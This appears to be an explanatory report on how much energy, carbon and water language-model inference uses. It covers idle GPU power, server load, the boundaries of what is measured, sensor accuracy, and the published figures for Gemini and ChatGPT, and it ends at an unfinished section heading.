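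The replays don't show how much energy OpenAI's or Microsoft's own GPUs use while waiting for requests. They ran one 13-billion-parameter model on L40S GPUs for 30 minutes per trace. A faster GPU would finish each request sooner and wait longer, while a larger model would take longer per request and reduce the waiting. The original services had many more GPUs, so the researchers scaled the traces down while preserving their bursts. They also kept the number of GPUs fixed, which rules out autoscaling (adding and removing GPUs as demand changes). They counted every gap between requests, however short, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with those from the university cluster.

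Later papers may omit these qualifications. The *WattGPU* paper by Fadel Argerich and colleagues, for example, cites the 7% to 65% range as a measurement of industry leaders' online deployments.

### Why a waiting GPU draws so much power

Vadari (2026), in *The Model Parking Tax*, looked for the cause of the extra power. When a program starts to use an NVIDIA GPU, it opens a CUDA context, the working state through which it sends instructions to the GPU. Vadari measured the power of idle GPUs without a context, then with one, and then with increasing amounts of memory filled.

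| GPU | Idle, no context | Idle, context open | Extra power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (PCIe version) | 54 W | 80 W | 26 W |
| H100 | 72 W | 122 W | 50 W |
| B200 | 182 W | 234 W | 52 W |
| L40S | 36 W | 103 W | 67 W |

The context alone accounts for the extra power. Once it is open, the GPU keeps its clock speed high even when idle. On the H100, the clock rose from 345 to 1,980 megahertz. Filling the memory changed the power by less than one watt on every GPU, and the power draw was the same with a real 7-billion-parameter model loaded as with a block of empty data of similar size. This is physically plausible because memory chips must regularly refresh all their cells, whether or not they hold useful data.

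A large model therefore draws no more power while waiting for requests than a small one, unless it occupies more GPUs. On a server with four H100s, Vadari measured about 52 extra watts for each GPU in use, regardless of how the model was divided among them.

NVIDIA's software keeps the clock high so that the GPU can respond quickly. In late 2025, the company added a setting, CUDA_DISABLE_PERF_BOOST, that lets the clock fall when the GPU is idle. The setting removed roughly 95% to 100% of the extra power on all the GPUs tested. The idle power of an H100 running vLLM fell from 129 to 73 watts. The first request after a minute without traffic took 683 milliseconds instead of 546, but the following requests were as fast as before.

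In the earlier example of a server that receives one request a minute, lowering the idle power from 120 to 73 watts would cut the energy per request from 9,300 to about 6,700 joules. This would save more than a quarter, but each request would still use far more energy than it would on a busy server.

The extra power can differ even between versions of the same GPU. Another version of the A100 drew only 11 extra watts. Vadari also collected data from 14 H100s in production, where GPUs with an open context drew 71 watts more than those without one. That comparison is less reliable because it involves different GPUs, and idle power varied by about 23 watts between the two servers. The H100s were also used very little, averaging 0.11% utilisation over 18 days.

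Operators can avoid the extra power altogether by unloading a model when nobody is using it, but reloading it takes energy and time. Vadari estimates the break-even time as

$$T^* = \frac{P_{\text{load}} \times t_{\text{load}}}{P_{\text{extra}}}$$

$P_{\text{load}}$ is the GPU's power during loading, $t_{\text{load}}$ is the loading time and $P_{\text{extra}}$ is the extra power of a waiting GPU. For a 70-billion-parameter model that loads in 45 seconds at 300 watts, $T^*$ on an H100 is about 4.5 minutes, so unloading saves energy if the next request is further away than that. The formula overstates the time because the GPU would draw 72 watts during loading anyway, and subtracting that gives about 3.4 minutes. But the next user has to wait 45 seconds for the model to load, which few chat services would accept.

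### Packing the work onto fewer GPUs

An operator can also leave some GPUs idle by sending their requests to others. Lei and colleagues tested this consolidation on eight GPUs with the Azure Code trace, which had the most waiting. The balanced case split requests evenly across all eight GPUs, while the other two cases sent most of them to four GPUs or to two.

Consolidation cut the group's GPU energy to 56% of the balanced case. The average utilisation of the eight GPUs hardly changed, so an operator watching only utilisation would have missed the saving. The 95th-percentile latency, the delay that only the slowest 5% of requests exceed, rose by 80% with four active GPUs and by 93% with two.

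Some of the saving may have come from lower clock speeds rather than consolidation, because the researchers also lowered the clocks of the lightly loaded GPUs in the two unbalanced cases. They had tested lower clocks separately on one L40S with the same trace, using a program that slowed the GPU after three seconds of inactivity.

| Clocks lowered while waiting | Average GPU power | 95th-percentile latency |
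|---|---|---|
| None | 124 W | 2.31 s |
| Compute clock | 96 W | 2.99 s |
| Compute and memory clocks | 82 W | 6.03 s |

Lower clocks alone saved 22% to 34% of the energy. Vadari's tests suggest that NVIDIA's setting adds much less latency on the H100 and A100. Vadari didn't measure this effect on the L40S.

Large operators have more ways to match their running GPUs to demand. Google reports that it moves models among its chips in near real time as demand changes. *SageServe* (2025), a system designed around Microsoft's workloads, forecasts traffic and adjusts the number of copies of each model in each region, because a fixed number can leave too much capacity in one place and too little in another. But autoscaling doesn't always save energy. Lei and colleagues point out that an operator who adds GPUs aggressively to keep delays short may end up running more of them.

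### The energy of a whole day

Load-weighted energy is the total energy of a period divided by the total work done in it:

$$E_{\text{load}} = \frac{\sum_i P_i\,t_i}{\sum_i r_i\,t_i}$$

Here $P_i$ is the server's average power in period $i$, $t_i$ is the length of the period and $r_i$ is the number of tokens generated per second.

Suppose the server in Luo and colleagues' test spends 12 hours a day at its lowest load, 8 hours at four requests a second and 4 hours at its highest load.

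| Offered requests per second | Hours | Energy | Tokens | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 14.2 kWh | 17.3 million | 2.96 J |
| 4 | 8 | 10.6 kWh | 33.4 million | 1.15 J |
| 16 | 4 | 5.5 kWh | 21.5 million | 0.92 J |
| Whole day | 24 | 30.3 kWh | 72.2 million | 1.51 J |

The day's average is 1.51 joules per token, 1.64 times the peak figure of 0.92. Multiplying the day's tokens by the peak figure gives 18.4 kilowatt-hours, 39% less than the electricity used.

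A tempting mistake is to average the hourly ratios:

$$\frac{12 \times 2.955 + 8 \times 1.147 + 4 \times 0.920}{24} = 2.01\ \text{J per token}$$

A simple average of the hourly figures for energy per token is too high because it gives every hour the same weight. The quiet hours use more energy per token and make up half the day, but they produce only 24% of the tokens. Multiplying the average by the day's tokens gives 40 kilowatt-hours, a third more than the server used.

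The server was probably overloaded at 16 requests a second, and no operator would want to run it that way for four hours a day. But using the measurements for 8 requests a second instead raises the average to only 1.52 joules.

This server is busy by the standards of many organisations, with about eight requests in progress even in its quiet hours. A company might use the same server only during office hours, with one request a second for 8 hours and none for the other 16. Luo and colleagues saw the two GPUs' power fall to about 150 watts during pauses in a coding task, and the rest of the server drew about 520 watts at the lowest load. If the rest of the server draws as much overnight, the day's average is 6.3 joules per token, nearly seven times the peak figure. If it draws half as much overnight, the average is 5.0 joules per token.

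### Load can change the best choice of hardware

A benchmark at full load can also lead an operator to choose the wrong GPU. Fadel Argerich and colleagues compared GPUs for a lightly used server running Llama 3.1 8B, with a limit of 25 milliseconds on the average time between tokens. The A30, a smaller GPU from 2021, drew 43% less power than the H100. Since both GPUs would run all day and answer the same few requests, the A30 would also use 43% less GPU energy.

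The manufacturer's specifications can rank GPUs in the wrong order for a lightly used deployment, because they describe GPUs at full speed and a lightly used GPU spends most of its time waiting. By these specifications, the H100 can do 2.09 trillion operations a second per watt of rated power, and the A30 only 1.00 trillion. Choosing the GPU with the lowest rated power doesn't work either, because the L4, rated at only 72 watts, is too slow to meet the latency limit.

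At full load, the H100 would very likely be more energy-efficient than the A30. Decode speed depends mainly on how fast the GPU reads its memory, and at rated power this version of the H100 can read about 9.9 gigabytes per joule, compared with 5.7 for the A30. It also has almost four times as much memory, so it can run larger batches. As traffic grows, the H100 must at some point become the better choice, but the comparison doesn't show where.

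The best settings for a given GPU can change with load as well. For their two-GPU server, Luo and colleagues compared different limits on the power of each GPU. At four requests a second, a limit of 300 watts gave the lowest energy per token, 1.167 joules compared with 1.215 at 400 watts. When the server solved mathematics problems one at a time, lowering the limit from 400 to 300 watts raised the energy per token 2.5-fold. An operator who chose the 300-watt limit from the busier test would waste a lot of energy on single requests. (The requests in the two tests also differed in length, so load may not explain the whole difference.)

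*AdaptShift* (2026) reports a similar result for clock speed. A lower clock reduces power but can make the work take longer. The speed that uses the least energy per request depends on the request rate, even for the same model and request length.

### The case that public estimates are too high

Peak figures are too low for quiet servers, but Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) argue in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* that overestimates are the more important error in public debate. They argue that widely cited estimates come from poorly optimised tests and overstate the energy use of large commercial services 4- to 20-fold. The researchers work at Microsoft, and the journal *Joule* has since published their study.

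Their own estimate starts from the speed of a full server:

$$E = \text{PUE} \times \frac{P \times L}{\text{TPS}}$$

The server energy used for an answer is the server's power, $P$, times the number of tokens in the answer, $L$, divided by the number of tokens the server generates per second, TPS. Suppose a server with eight H100s draws 7.1 kilowatts, 70% of its maximum, and generates 2,000 tokens a second. A 300-token answer then takes about 1,070 joules. Multiplying by a PUE of 1.15 brings the total to about 0.34 watt-hours.

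Oviedo and colleagues took speeds from published benchmarks of well-optimised, fully loaded servers and drew 10,000 random combinations of answer length, power and PUE. For three models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median energy use was 0.31 watt-hours per query, with the middle half between 0.16 and 0.60. For long reasoning answers, which had a median length of 5,000 tokens, the median energy use was 3.91 watt-hours.

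They compared their results with higher estimates from the AI Energy Score, the International Energy Agency (IEA) and a 2023 paper by de Vries. Where they could, they adjusted the older figures for the more compact number format they assume.

| Earlier estimate | Model | Earlier figure | Oviedo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Energy Score | Llama 3.1 70B | 1.01 Wh | 0.09 Wh |
| IEA | Mixtral 8x22B | 1.25 Wh | 0.06 Wh |
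| IEA | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.25 Wh | 0.63 Wh |
| De Vries | ChatGPT | 2.9 Wh | 0.31 Wh |

According to Oviedo and colleagues, these estimates left out batching and other basic optimisations that every large service uses. The measurements in earlier sections support this explanation, since running requests one at a time can easily raise energy per token tenfold.

The companies' own figures also fit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, and Google reported a median of 0.24 watt-hours for Gemini. Google's figure is stronger evidence because the company measured it across its machines, including idle ones it keeps ready. But neither company published its model sizes or answer lengths, so a small model on a half-empty server could use as much energy per query as a large model on a full one.

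ML.ENERGY, like the study, measures full batches, so their agreement supports the study's estimate of a full server's energy use. It is weaker evidence about real services, because it doesn't show how full commercial servers are.

Oviedo and colleagues also expect energy per query to keep falling. They estimate that better models, serving software and hardware could together reduce it 8- to 20-fold, and they warn policymakers against alarming claims drawn from narrow benchmarks. They acknowledge that lower energy use per query may encourage people to make more queries, which could raise total energy use.

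### How full are the servers?

The figure of 0.31 watt-hours doesn't include quiet hours. Oviedo and colleagues account for them only when they calculate the electricity use of a whole service. They assume that load rises and falls smoothly between 50% and 100% of capacity each day, averaging 75%, which raises energy use by 8%. Networking and spare machines add 10% each, and the three increases compound to 31%.

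The 8% depends on the assumed load. The supplement takes a server that draws 2.7 kilowatts when idle and 11.3 at full load, with a straight line between them. If $f$ is the average load as a fraction of capacity, energy per query rises by a factor of

$$\frac{2.7 + 8.6f}{11.3f}$$

| Average load | Increase over full load |
|---|---|
| 75% | 1.08-fold |
| 50% | 1.24-fold |
| 25% | 1.72-fold |
| 10% | 3.15-fold |

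The straight-line formula fits an operator who fills some servers with requests and leaves the others idle. If a quarter of the servers are full, the average power across all of them is exactly what the formula gives for 25% load. If the operator instead spreads the requests evenly, every server runs small batches at high power, and energy per token can increase much more. The server in Luo and colleagues' test used 3.2 times as much energy per token at 27% of its highest output as it did at its peak. The formula gives 1.65 times for the same load, although it describes a server with different hardware.

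Oviedo and colleagues may well be right about the main services of the largest companies, which have enough traffic to fill their batches and can move capacity between models and regions. The researchers say their simulation assumes relatively high utilisation, typical of large production services. It therefore doesn't contradict the results of Lei and colleagues, which apply to models that stay loaded on a fixed set of GPUs.

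Even for a large service, multiplying the median of 0.31 watt-hours by the number of queries underestimates total energy use, because a few long answers use much of the energy. The study's total for a billion ordinary queries is 0.73 gigawatt-hours, or 0.73 watt-hours each, which is about 2.4 times the median. Quiet hours, networking and spare machines account for a factor of only 1.31, and most of the rest comes from using the mean instead of the median.

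Uptime Institute's *Interactive AI token energy and carbon tool* (2026) notes that published figures often reflect highly optimised, busy systems, while businesses may have uneven demand and long idle periods. The same distinction applies to a hospital or university that runs its own model. A server that a large cloud company reserves for one customer can be just as lightly used as one in the customer's own building.

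For such a server, one day's energy readings and token counts are more useful than a benchmark. If the operator has only a benchmark, a full-load figure multiplied by a factor to allow for quiet hours may be closer to actual energy use than a figure measured one request at a time. At 10% average load with requests packed together, that factor is about 3, while the AI Energy Score figure for Llama 3.1 70B is 11 times the full-load estimate.

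## How much energy does a GPU-only reading leave out?

Most of the measurements in the earlier sections come from sensors on the GPU board, which don't measure the rest of the server. In the two-GPU server that Luo and colleagues tested, the GPUs accounted for 55% to 59% of the power, so a GPU-only reading missed 41% to 45%. Spare machines and cooling add to the gap. The gap varies between machines, sometimes enough to change which of two machines looks more efficient.

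### From the GPU to the building

A GPU board holds the chip, its memory and the circuits that supply them with power. Programs can read the board's power draw through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) or a command-line tool, nvidia-smi. On many GPUs, NVML also keeps a running total of the energy used, like a household electricity meter.

The server's main processors and memory prepare requests and send work to the GPUs. Intel processors estimate or measure their own energy use, and often that of the main memory, and report it through an interface called RAPL (Running Average Power Limit). The reading covers everything running on the processor, so on a shared machine it includes other people's programs.

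The server also has fans, drives and power supplies, which lose some energy as heat. Many servers contain a small management computer that reports total power through the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI). *Harvesting energy consumption on European HPC systems* (2025) notes that these readings are accurate enough despite being infrequent, but that energy figures calculated from them may be less precise.

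*Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) used a calibrated external meter as an independent check, connecting it to all four power supplies of a server with four H100s. The meter's accuracy is 0.07% of the reading plus 0.04% of the measuring range.

| What to add | Usual instrument | What the instrument misses |
|---|---|---|
| GPU board | NVML | The rest of the server |
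| Processors and main memory | RAPL | GPUs, fans, drives and conversion losses |
| Fans, drives and power conversion | IPMI, or a meter at the wall or in the rack | Other servers and the building's cooling |
| Idle spare machines | The same meters, plus records of which machines serve the model | Machines missing from the records |
| Cooling and power delivery | The building's meters, usually summarised as PUE | Anything outside the building |

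Idle spare machines are easy to miss because no meter shows which service they belong to. The operator has to decide which machines to count and for how long.

### Where a server's power goes

Luo and colleagues recorded NVML, RAPL and IPMI readings together while a coding agent worked through 50 software tasks. A coding agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly reads files, runs commands and edits code. The server drew 1,406 watts on average.

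| Part of the server | Average power | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Two GPUs | 785 W | 56% |
| Two processors | 333 W | 24% |
| Main memory | 14 W | 1% |
| Everything else | 274 W | 19% |

The last row is the total minus the other three rows. Luo and colleagues estimate that about 133 of those watts went to fans, 50 to voltage conversion inside the server, 50 to losses in the power supplies and 41 to drives and other electronics.

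They had no external meter to check the total, so any error in the server's own sensor would end up in that last row. The RAPL and IPMI readings for the processors' power matched to within 0.6%, but this match doesn't test the total.

An average coding task used 2,989 kilojoules, or 830 watt-hours, of which a GPU-only reading would have missed about 370. The GPUs' share was similar in the other tests, at 59% for mathematics problems and 56% to 60% for chat at different request rates. (The paper gives the overall range as 55% to 59%.)

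The share varied so little partly because the GPUs were busy nearly all the time. They averaged 785 watts, close to the 800 they drew while running the model, so the 150-watt pauses took up very little of the time. If the rest of the server drew its usual 621 watts during a pause, the GPUs used only about a fifth of the server's power. For an agent that often waits for slow software tests, a GPU-only reading could therefore leave out a much larger share of the server's energy.

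This server has large processors for its number of GPUs, with two processors rated at 330 watts each and two 600-watt GPUs. In TokenPowerBench, Niu and colleagues tested servers with four H100s and two smaller processors. They report that GPUs typically use over 60% of the energy and fans only a few per cent.

### Google's account of a median prompt

Elsworth and colleagues included all five levels in their figure for Gemini in May 2025. They identified every model behind the app, including those that sort and rate prompts, and the machines each one ran on. They then divided the machines' total energy use over at least a day by the number of prompts.

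The result is a median across models. The researchers ranked the models by average energy per prompt and took the average for the model that served the middle prompt. They also calculated a narrower figure to compare with earlier studies.

| Component | Full boundary | Narrow boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Active AI chips | 0.14 Wh | 0.10 Wh |
| Processors and main memory | 0.06 Wh | Not counted |
| Idle machines | 0.02 Wh | Not counted |
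| Cooling and power delivery | 0.02 Wh | Not counted |
| Total | 0.24 Wh | 0.10 Wh |

The full figure is 2.4 times the narrow one. The wider measurement boundary accounts for a factor of about 1.7. The remaining factor of 1.4 arises because the researchers based the narrow figure on only the 10% of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt, to imitate a busy benchmark.

Multiplying a GPU reading by 1.7 may not give the full energy. Google measured power at the power supplies of the trays that hold its AI chips, so its 0.14 watt-hours probably includes conversion losses that NVML misses.

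The two-GPU server that Luo and colleagues tested used 1.7 to 1.8 times as much energy as its GPUs alone, not counting idle machines or cooling. At Google, the chips and their host computers together used 1.4 times as much as the chips alone, and idle machines and cooling added another fifth to that. If they added the same proportion to the two-GPU server, its full energy use would be 2.0 to 2.2 times the GPU reading.

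Other suggested corrections differ. According to Elsworth and colleagues, the AI Energy Score suggests adding 30% for the processors and memory, then assuming a PUE of 1.2, which gives a combined factor of 1.56. *MIT Technology Review* doubled the GPU energy figures in its coverage of ML.ENERGY's results.

Google's boundary leaves out the internet connection, users' devices, data storage and the training of the models. The researchers treat the network inside the data centre as negligible for text prompts. OpenAI gave no boundary for its figure of 0.34 watt-hours, so it could be comparable to either of Google's figures, 0.24 or 0.10.

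### A wider boundary can change the ranking

Some newer products, such as NVIDIA's GB10 for small desktop computers and its GH200 for servers, combine a GPU and a processor in one package. Yang and Armour compared both with the RTX PRO 6000, a conventional GPU board, using the same models at full load.

| Chip | Package energy relative to its own GPU reading | GPU energy relative to the RTX PRO 6000 | Package energy relative to the RTX PRO 6000 |
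|---|---|---|---|
| GB10 | 1.69 | 0.61 | 1.03 |
| GH200 | 1.125 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

The GB10 uses 39% less energy than the RTX PRO 6000 by its GPU reading, but 3% more by its package reading. The result changes partly because the RTX PRO 6000's board reading includes its memory, while the GB10's GPU reading excludes the memory that its GPU and processor share. The GPU uses 59% of the GB10 package's energy, the processor cores use 10%, and the memory and other parts use the remaining 31%.

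The package comparison instead favors the RTX PRO 6000, because it includes the GB10's processor but not the one in the RTX PRO 6000's host computer. It also leaves out power-supply losses, fans and drives on both machines.

The parts of the GB10 package outside the GPU draw about 34 watts, which implies about 83 watts for the whole package. The GB10 takes much longer than the RTX PRO 6000 to do the same work, so even a few uncounted watts add up. The computer with the RTX PRO 6000 probably draws more uncounted power, but for less time. Measurements at the wall could therefore show either machine using less energy.

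Most GB10 users would struggle to make this comparison. In *The Energy Blind Spot*, Panigrahy and Tyagi (2026) checked seven measurement interfaces on an ASUS computer with this chip and found only one energy-related reading, the GPU's power.

The GB10's built-in software tracks energy for the processor and the whole package. Programmers can read those values through an undocumented interface, but NVIDIA has said it has no plans to expose the processor's readings. Yang and Armour's package figures probably come from these counters.

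*Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) calculates energy from the GPU power that nvidia-smi reports. On a GB10, this would typically leave out about 40% of the package's energy.

### Can one correction factor serve every machine?

In *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction for Parallelized LLM Inference with PIE-P*, Dutt, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested how well GPU energy predicts the energy of a whole server. They ran 12 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on a server with four RTX A6000 GPUs, and measured the server's total power with an external meter.

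Predictions from GPU energy were wrong by an average of 28.5% for the best model and 44.2% for the worst. When the researchers fitted the prediction to some models and tested it on another from the same family, the average errors were 47% to 57%.

Dutt and colleagues describe these predictions as simple regressions, which would normally correct for a constant missing share. But the first set of errors is about as large as the share a raw GPU reading would miss, so the researchers may have used the readings uncorrected. In that case, the right correction factor would range from about 1.4 to 1.8, depending on the model. On either interpretation, a single factor doesn't work well across models, even on the same server. The experiment used only one server, so it can't show how much the factor varies between servers.

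GPUs sharing a model have to exchange results and wait for each other, which used between 14% and 35% of the server's energy for the Vicuna models. The researchers' method, PIE-P, also uses details of the model and the activity of the processors and GPUs. It reduced the average error to 17.6% when each model was split across several GPUs.

Ready-made estimation software has similar problems. CodeCarbon, a widely used tool, combines sensor readings with assumptions about parts it can't measure. *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (2025) compared CodeCarbon and a simpler estimation method with external measurements in hundreds of AI experiments and found errors of up to 40%.

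For a particular machine, adding a fixed number of watts may work better than multiplying by a factor. In the chat test by Luo and colleagues, everything except the GPUs drew between 509 and 573 watts at all five request rates. Yang and Armour also found that the extra power on the GB10 and GH200 stayed roughly constant. With $R$ requests completed per second, the estimate is

$$E_{\text{server}} \approx E_{\text{GPU}} + \frac{P_{\text{rest}}}{R}$$

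where $E_{\text{server}}$ and $E_{\text{GPU}}$ are the energy per request for the whole server and its GPUs, and $P_{\text{rest}}$ is the power of everything else in the server.

If $P_{\text{rest}}$ is 540 watts, it adds 108 joules per request at five requests a second. If it stays the same at one request a minute, it adds 32,400 joules, or 9 watt-hours, per request. A factor measured on the busy server would leave out most of that energy. An operator can find $P_{\text{rest}}$ by subtracting the GPUs' power from a wall-meter reading, ideally both when the server is busy and when it is quiet.

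### Errors in the GPU reading

The GPU reading itself may be too high or too low. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) examined more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs and, where they had physical access, checked the readings with a meter between the power supply and the GPU.

Researchers found that the power reading was usually within about 5% of the true value, in either direction. For a 700-watt GPU, that is an error of up to 35 watts, although NVIDIA's documentation claims an accuracy of 5 watts. The likely cause is small manufacturing differences in the resistors that measure the current.

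The sensor's error is almost proportional to power on any one GPU, so it hardly affects comparisons between two settings on the same GPU. However, sensor error alone could create an apparent difference of about 10% between two different GPUs.

Some GPUs also measure their power only part of the time. Every 100 milliseconds, the A100 reports its average power over just 25 milliseconds, and the H100's "instant" reading does the same. For a short program, the reading will be too low if most of the work happens in the gaps and too high if most of it happens during the measured intervals.

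Yang and colleagues first ran nine test programs once each and used the uncorrected readings. The energy figures were wrong by 39% on average and by up to 70%. They then repeated each program many times, added short pauses where needed so that the sensor sampled different parts of it, and corrected for the sensor's delay. The average error fell to about 5%, which was mostly the resistor error.

A ten-minute serving test includes about 6,000 measured intervals, so timing errors should mostly cancel out, but the resistor error remains however long the test runs.

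More recent studies often use NVML's running total of energy. Vellaisamy and colleagues chose it because the ordinary power reading on their H100s and H200s is averaged over a second, which is too long for short tests. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) reports that data-centre GPUs provide this total but many workstation and consumer models don't, so its software adds up power samples on those instead.

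Even NVIDIA's instantaneous readings change only about ten times a second, according to *PowerSensor3* (2025). The running total avoids gaps between a program's samples, but it can't remove a resistor error if it relies on the same sensor.

AMD's sensors can also lag behind the actual power. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) notes that the MI250X reports a running average, which blurs sudden changes. Built-in sensors can be reliable for steady work. Enskat and Wiesner (2026) report in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* that internal readings agreed with wall measurements for two of the devices they tested.

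A GPU power reading may also include other components. On the GH200, Yang and colleagues found that the "instant" reading included the CPU and probably its memory, while the "average" reading covered only the GPU. Using the "instant" reading would therefore overstate the GPU's energy.

### When a GPU reading is a lower bound

Researchers often call GPU energy a lower bound on total energy, meaning that the total can't be smaller. This is true for a single run:

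$$E_{\text{full}} = E_{\text{GPU}} + E_{\text{rest}} \geq E_{\text{GPU}}$$

The inequality holds because the rest of the equipment can't use a negative amount of energy. But both sides must cover the same machines, requests and period, and $E_{\text{GPU}}$ must be the GPU's true energy. If the sensor may read up to 5% too high, a reading of 100 joules means only that the GPU used at least about 95 joules. On an ordinary server, the other parts add much more than 5%, so the reading will almost always be below the server's total.

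A GPU-only reading from one deployment can be higher than a whole-server reading from another. When Luo and colleagues ran mathematics problems one at a time, the GPUs alone used 17.5 joules per token. In the chat test at 16 requests a second, the whole server used 0.92 joules per token, 19 times less. The tasks were different, but the same thing happened within the chat test, where the GPUs alone used 1.65 joules per token at one request a second, more than the whole server used at 16.

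The errors from boundary and load compound when a GPU-only reading at high load is used to estimate a whole server's energy use at low load. At one request a second, the whole server used 5.5 times as much energy per token as the GPUs alone did at 16 requests a second. Measuring the whole server at 16 requests a second would still leave the 3.2-fold difference between the two loads.

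## How is energy per request turned into carbon and water per request?

A language model server causes carbon emissions mainly at the power stations that supply it, and uses water both there and in the data centre's cooling system. Researchers cannot measure either quantity for a single request, so they multiply the request's energy use by averages for the data centre and the electricity grid.

### The formulas

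The operating carbon of a request is

$$C = E \times \text{PUE} \times g$$

Here $E$ is the computing energy of the request in kilowatt-hours, and $g$ is the carbon intensity of the grid in grams per kilowatt-hour. The result is in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that also counts other greenhouse gases by how much they warm the climate.

The operating water of a request, in litres, is

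$$W = E \times (\text{WUE} + \text{PUE} \times w)$$

Here $w$ is the off-site water that power stations use per kilowatt-hour they supply. PUE applies only to this term, because power stations supply the building's overheads as well as its computers. WUE is already the on-site water used per kilowatt-hour of computing energy, so it needs no such adjustment.

A request usually uses a fraction of a watt-hour, so smaller units are more convenient. One litre per kilowatt-hour equals one millilitre per watt-hour, and one gram per kilowatt-hour equals one milligram per watt-hour.

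The computing energy in the formulas covers the whole server, so using a GPU-only reading makes the carbon and water figures too low by the same percentage as the energy.

### Location-based and market-based carbon

Companies report the carbon intensity of their electricity in two ways. The location-based figure is the average for the grids their data centres draw from. The market-based figure gives them credit for carbon-free electricity they buy under contract, even if the power reaching their servers comes from other plants.

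Google's location-based figure for 2024 was 345 grams per kilowatt-hour. Purchases of carbon-free electricity reduced this by 251 grams, to a market-based figure of 94. The median Gemini prompt used 0.24 watt-hours, including the building's overhead, so it caused 83 milligrams of electricity emissions by the location-based method or 23 by the market-based method. Elsworth and colleagues report only the market-based result.

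The choice between market-based and location-based carbon intensity also affects trends. Elsworth and colleagues report that market-based electricity emissions per prompt fell 47-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Energy per prompt fell 33-fold, and the remaining factor of 1.4 came from a lower market-based intensity. Google's location-based intensity fell by only 6% between the two years used in the calculation, so the location-based reduction would have been about 35-fold.

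### Water withdrawn and water consumed

Water withdrawal is all the water that a site takes from a river, aquifer or public supply. Water consumption is the part that doesn't return to the local source, mostly because it evaporates. Wu, Hua and Ding (2025), in *Not All Water Consumption Is Equal*, use consumption because it better reflects how much a site reduces the water available in its region.

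On average, Google's data centres consume 80% of the water they withdraw, so a consumption figure of 0.26 millilitres corresponds to a withdrawal of about 0.33 millilitres. The gap can be much larger at a power station that takes in river water for cooling and returns most of it warmer. A reader who compares one study's withdrawal with another's consumption could mistake the gap for a difference between the models.

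### One answer at two request rates

Suppose the two-GPU server that Luo and colleagues tested generates a 400-token answer. At one request a second, the server used 2.955 joules per token, so the answer takes 1,182 joules, or 0.328 watt-hours. At 16 requests a second, it used 0.920 joules per token, so the same answer takes 0.102 watt-hours. With Google's water usage effectiveness (WUE) of 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, the answer uses 0.38 millilitres of on-site water at one request a second and 0.12 millilitres at 16.

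*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports off-site water use of 1.29 litres per kilowatt-hour for a data centre in Texas, with a PUE of 1.2 and a carbon intensity of 332 grams per kilowatt-hour. These values come from the data centre's operator and its electricity supplier.

| Per 400-token answer | 1 request a second | 16 requests a second |
|---|---|---|
| Computing energy | 0.328 Wh | 0.102 Wh |
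| On-site water | 0.38 mL | 0.12 mL |
| Off-site water | 0.51 mL | 0.16 mL |
| Total water | 0.89 mL | 0.28 mL |
| Operating carbon | 131 mg | 41 mg |

The example combines Google's cooling with Texan electricity, so it doesn't describe a real site. But the value in every row falls by the same factor of 3.2. At a fixed site and time, PUE, WUE, carbon intensity and off-site water per unit of electricity don't depend on the request rate, so carbon and water per request change in proportion to energy per request.

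The server draws 1,185 watts and accounts for 1.36 litres of cooling water an hour at the low rate, compared with 1,375 watts and 1.58 litres at the high rate. Each answer accounts for less water at the high rate because the server uses only 16% more water an hour but produces the equivalent of about 13,400 answers of this length instead of 3,600.

The difference in carbon per request between quiet and busy hours also depends on the grid's carbon intensity in those hours. Suppose the server is quiet at night, when the grid emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, and busy in the afternoon, when solar power lowers this to 250. Carbon per request is then 5.1 times as high at night, while energy per request is 3.2 times as high. If the grid were cleaner at night, the carbon ratio would be below 3.2. The day's average carbon per request is therefore the sum of each hour's energy multiplied by that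 hour's carbon intensity, divided by the number of requests completed that day.

Load has a large effect even compared with location. *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Llopis-Garcia, 2026) cites measurements by Dodge and colleagues in which the choice of region changed one training job's emissions by a factor of 3.7 and the hour of the day changed them by up to 8%.

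### How Google arrives at 0.26 millilitres

Elsworth and colleagues start with the 0.24 watt-hours of the median prompt and subtract the 0.02 used for cooling and power delivery. They multiply the remaining 0.22 by the WUE of 1.15, which gives 0.25 millilitres. The published figure is 0.26, and rounded inputs can explain the difference.

The energy figure reflects how busy Google's machines were, but the WUE is an average over a year and over all the data centres that support its language models. Google bases the WUE on the fresh water that enters the data centres minus the water they return.

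Such an average can be far from the value at any one site. Google says its new data centres in places with severe water shortages will normally cool with air, so their WUE should be close to zero. Sites that rely on evaporation must then be above the average. The same prompt could use almost no cooling water in one building and well over 0.26 millilitres in another, and it probably uses more in summer than in winter.

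Because the WUE is an annual average, the reported water per prompt can also change for reasons unrelated to cooling. Google's WUE was 1.15 in both 2023 and 2024, so by this method water per prompt must have fallen about 33-fold in the year to May 2025 because energy per prompt did. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 1.4 of the energy reduction to busier machines.

The largest omission is off-site water, which is used at power stations. Including it would add 0.31 millilitres with the Texan factor, for a total of 0.57. It would add 1.04 millilitres, for a total of 1.3, with the factor of 4.35 litres per kilowatt-hour that another research group uses for Microsoft's data centres. Neither factor describes the electricity that Google buys, but both suggest that the published figure covers less than half of the operating water.

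Elsworth and colleagues compare Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres of water per request with earlier estimates of 45 to 50. One of those estimates, by Li and colleagues for the older model GPT-3, includes off-site water, which Google's figure excludes. Even a fivefold correction for this would leave Google's figure far below the earlier ones, so most of the gap must come from other differences, such as the model, the hardware and the estimated energy.

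### A data centre that evaporates no water

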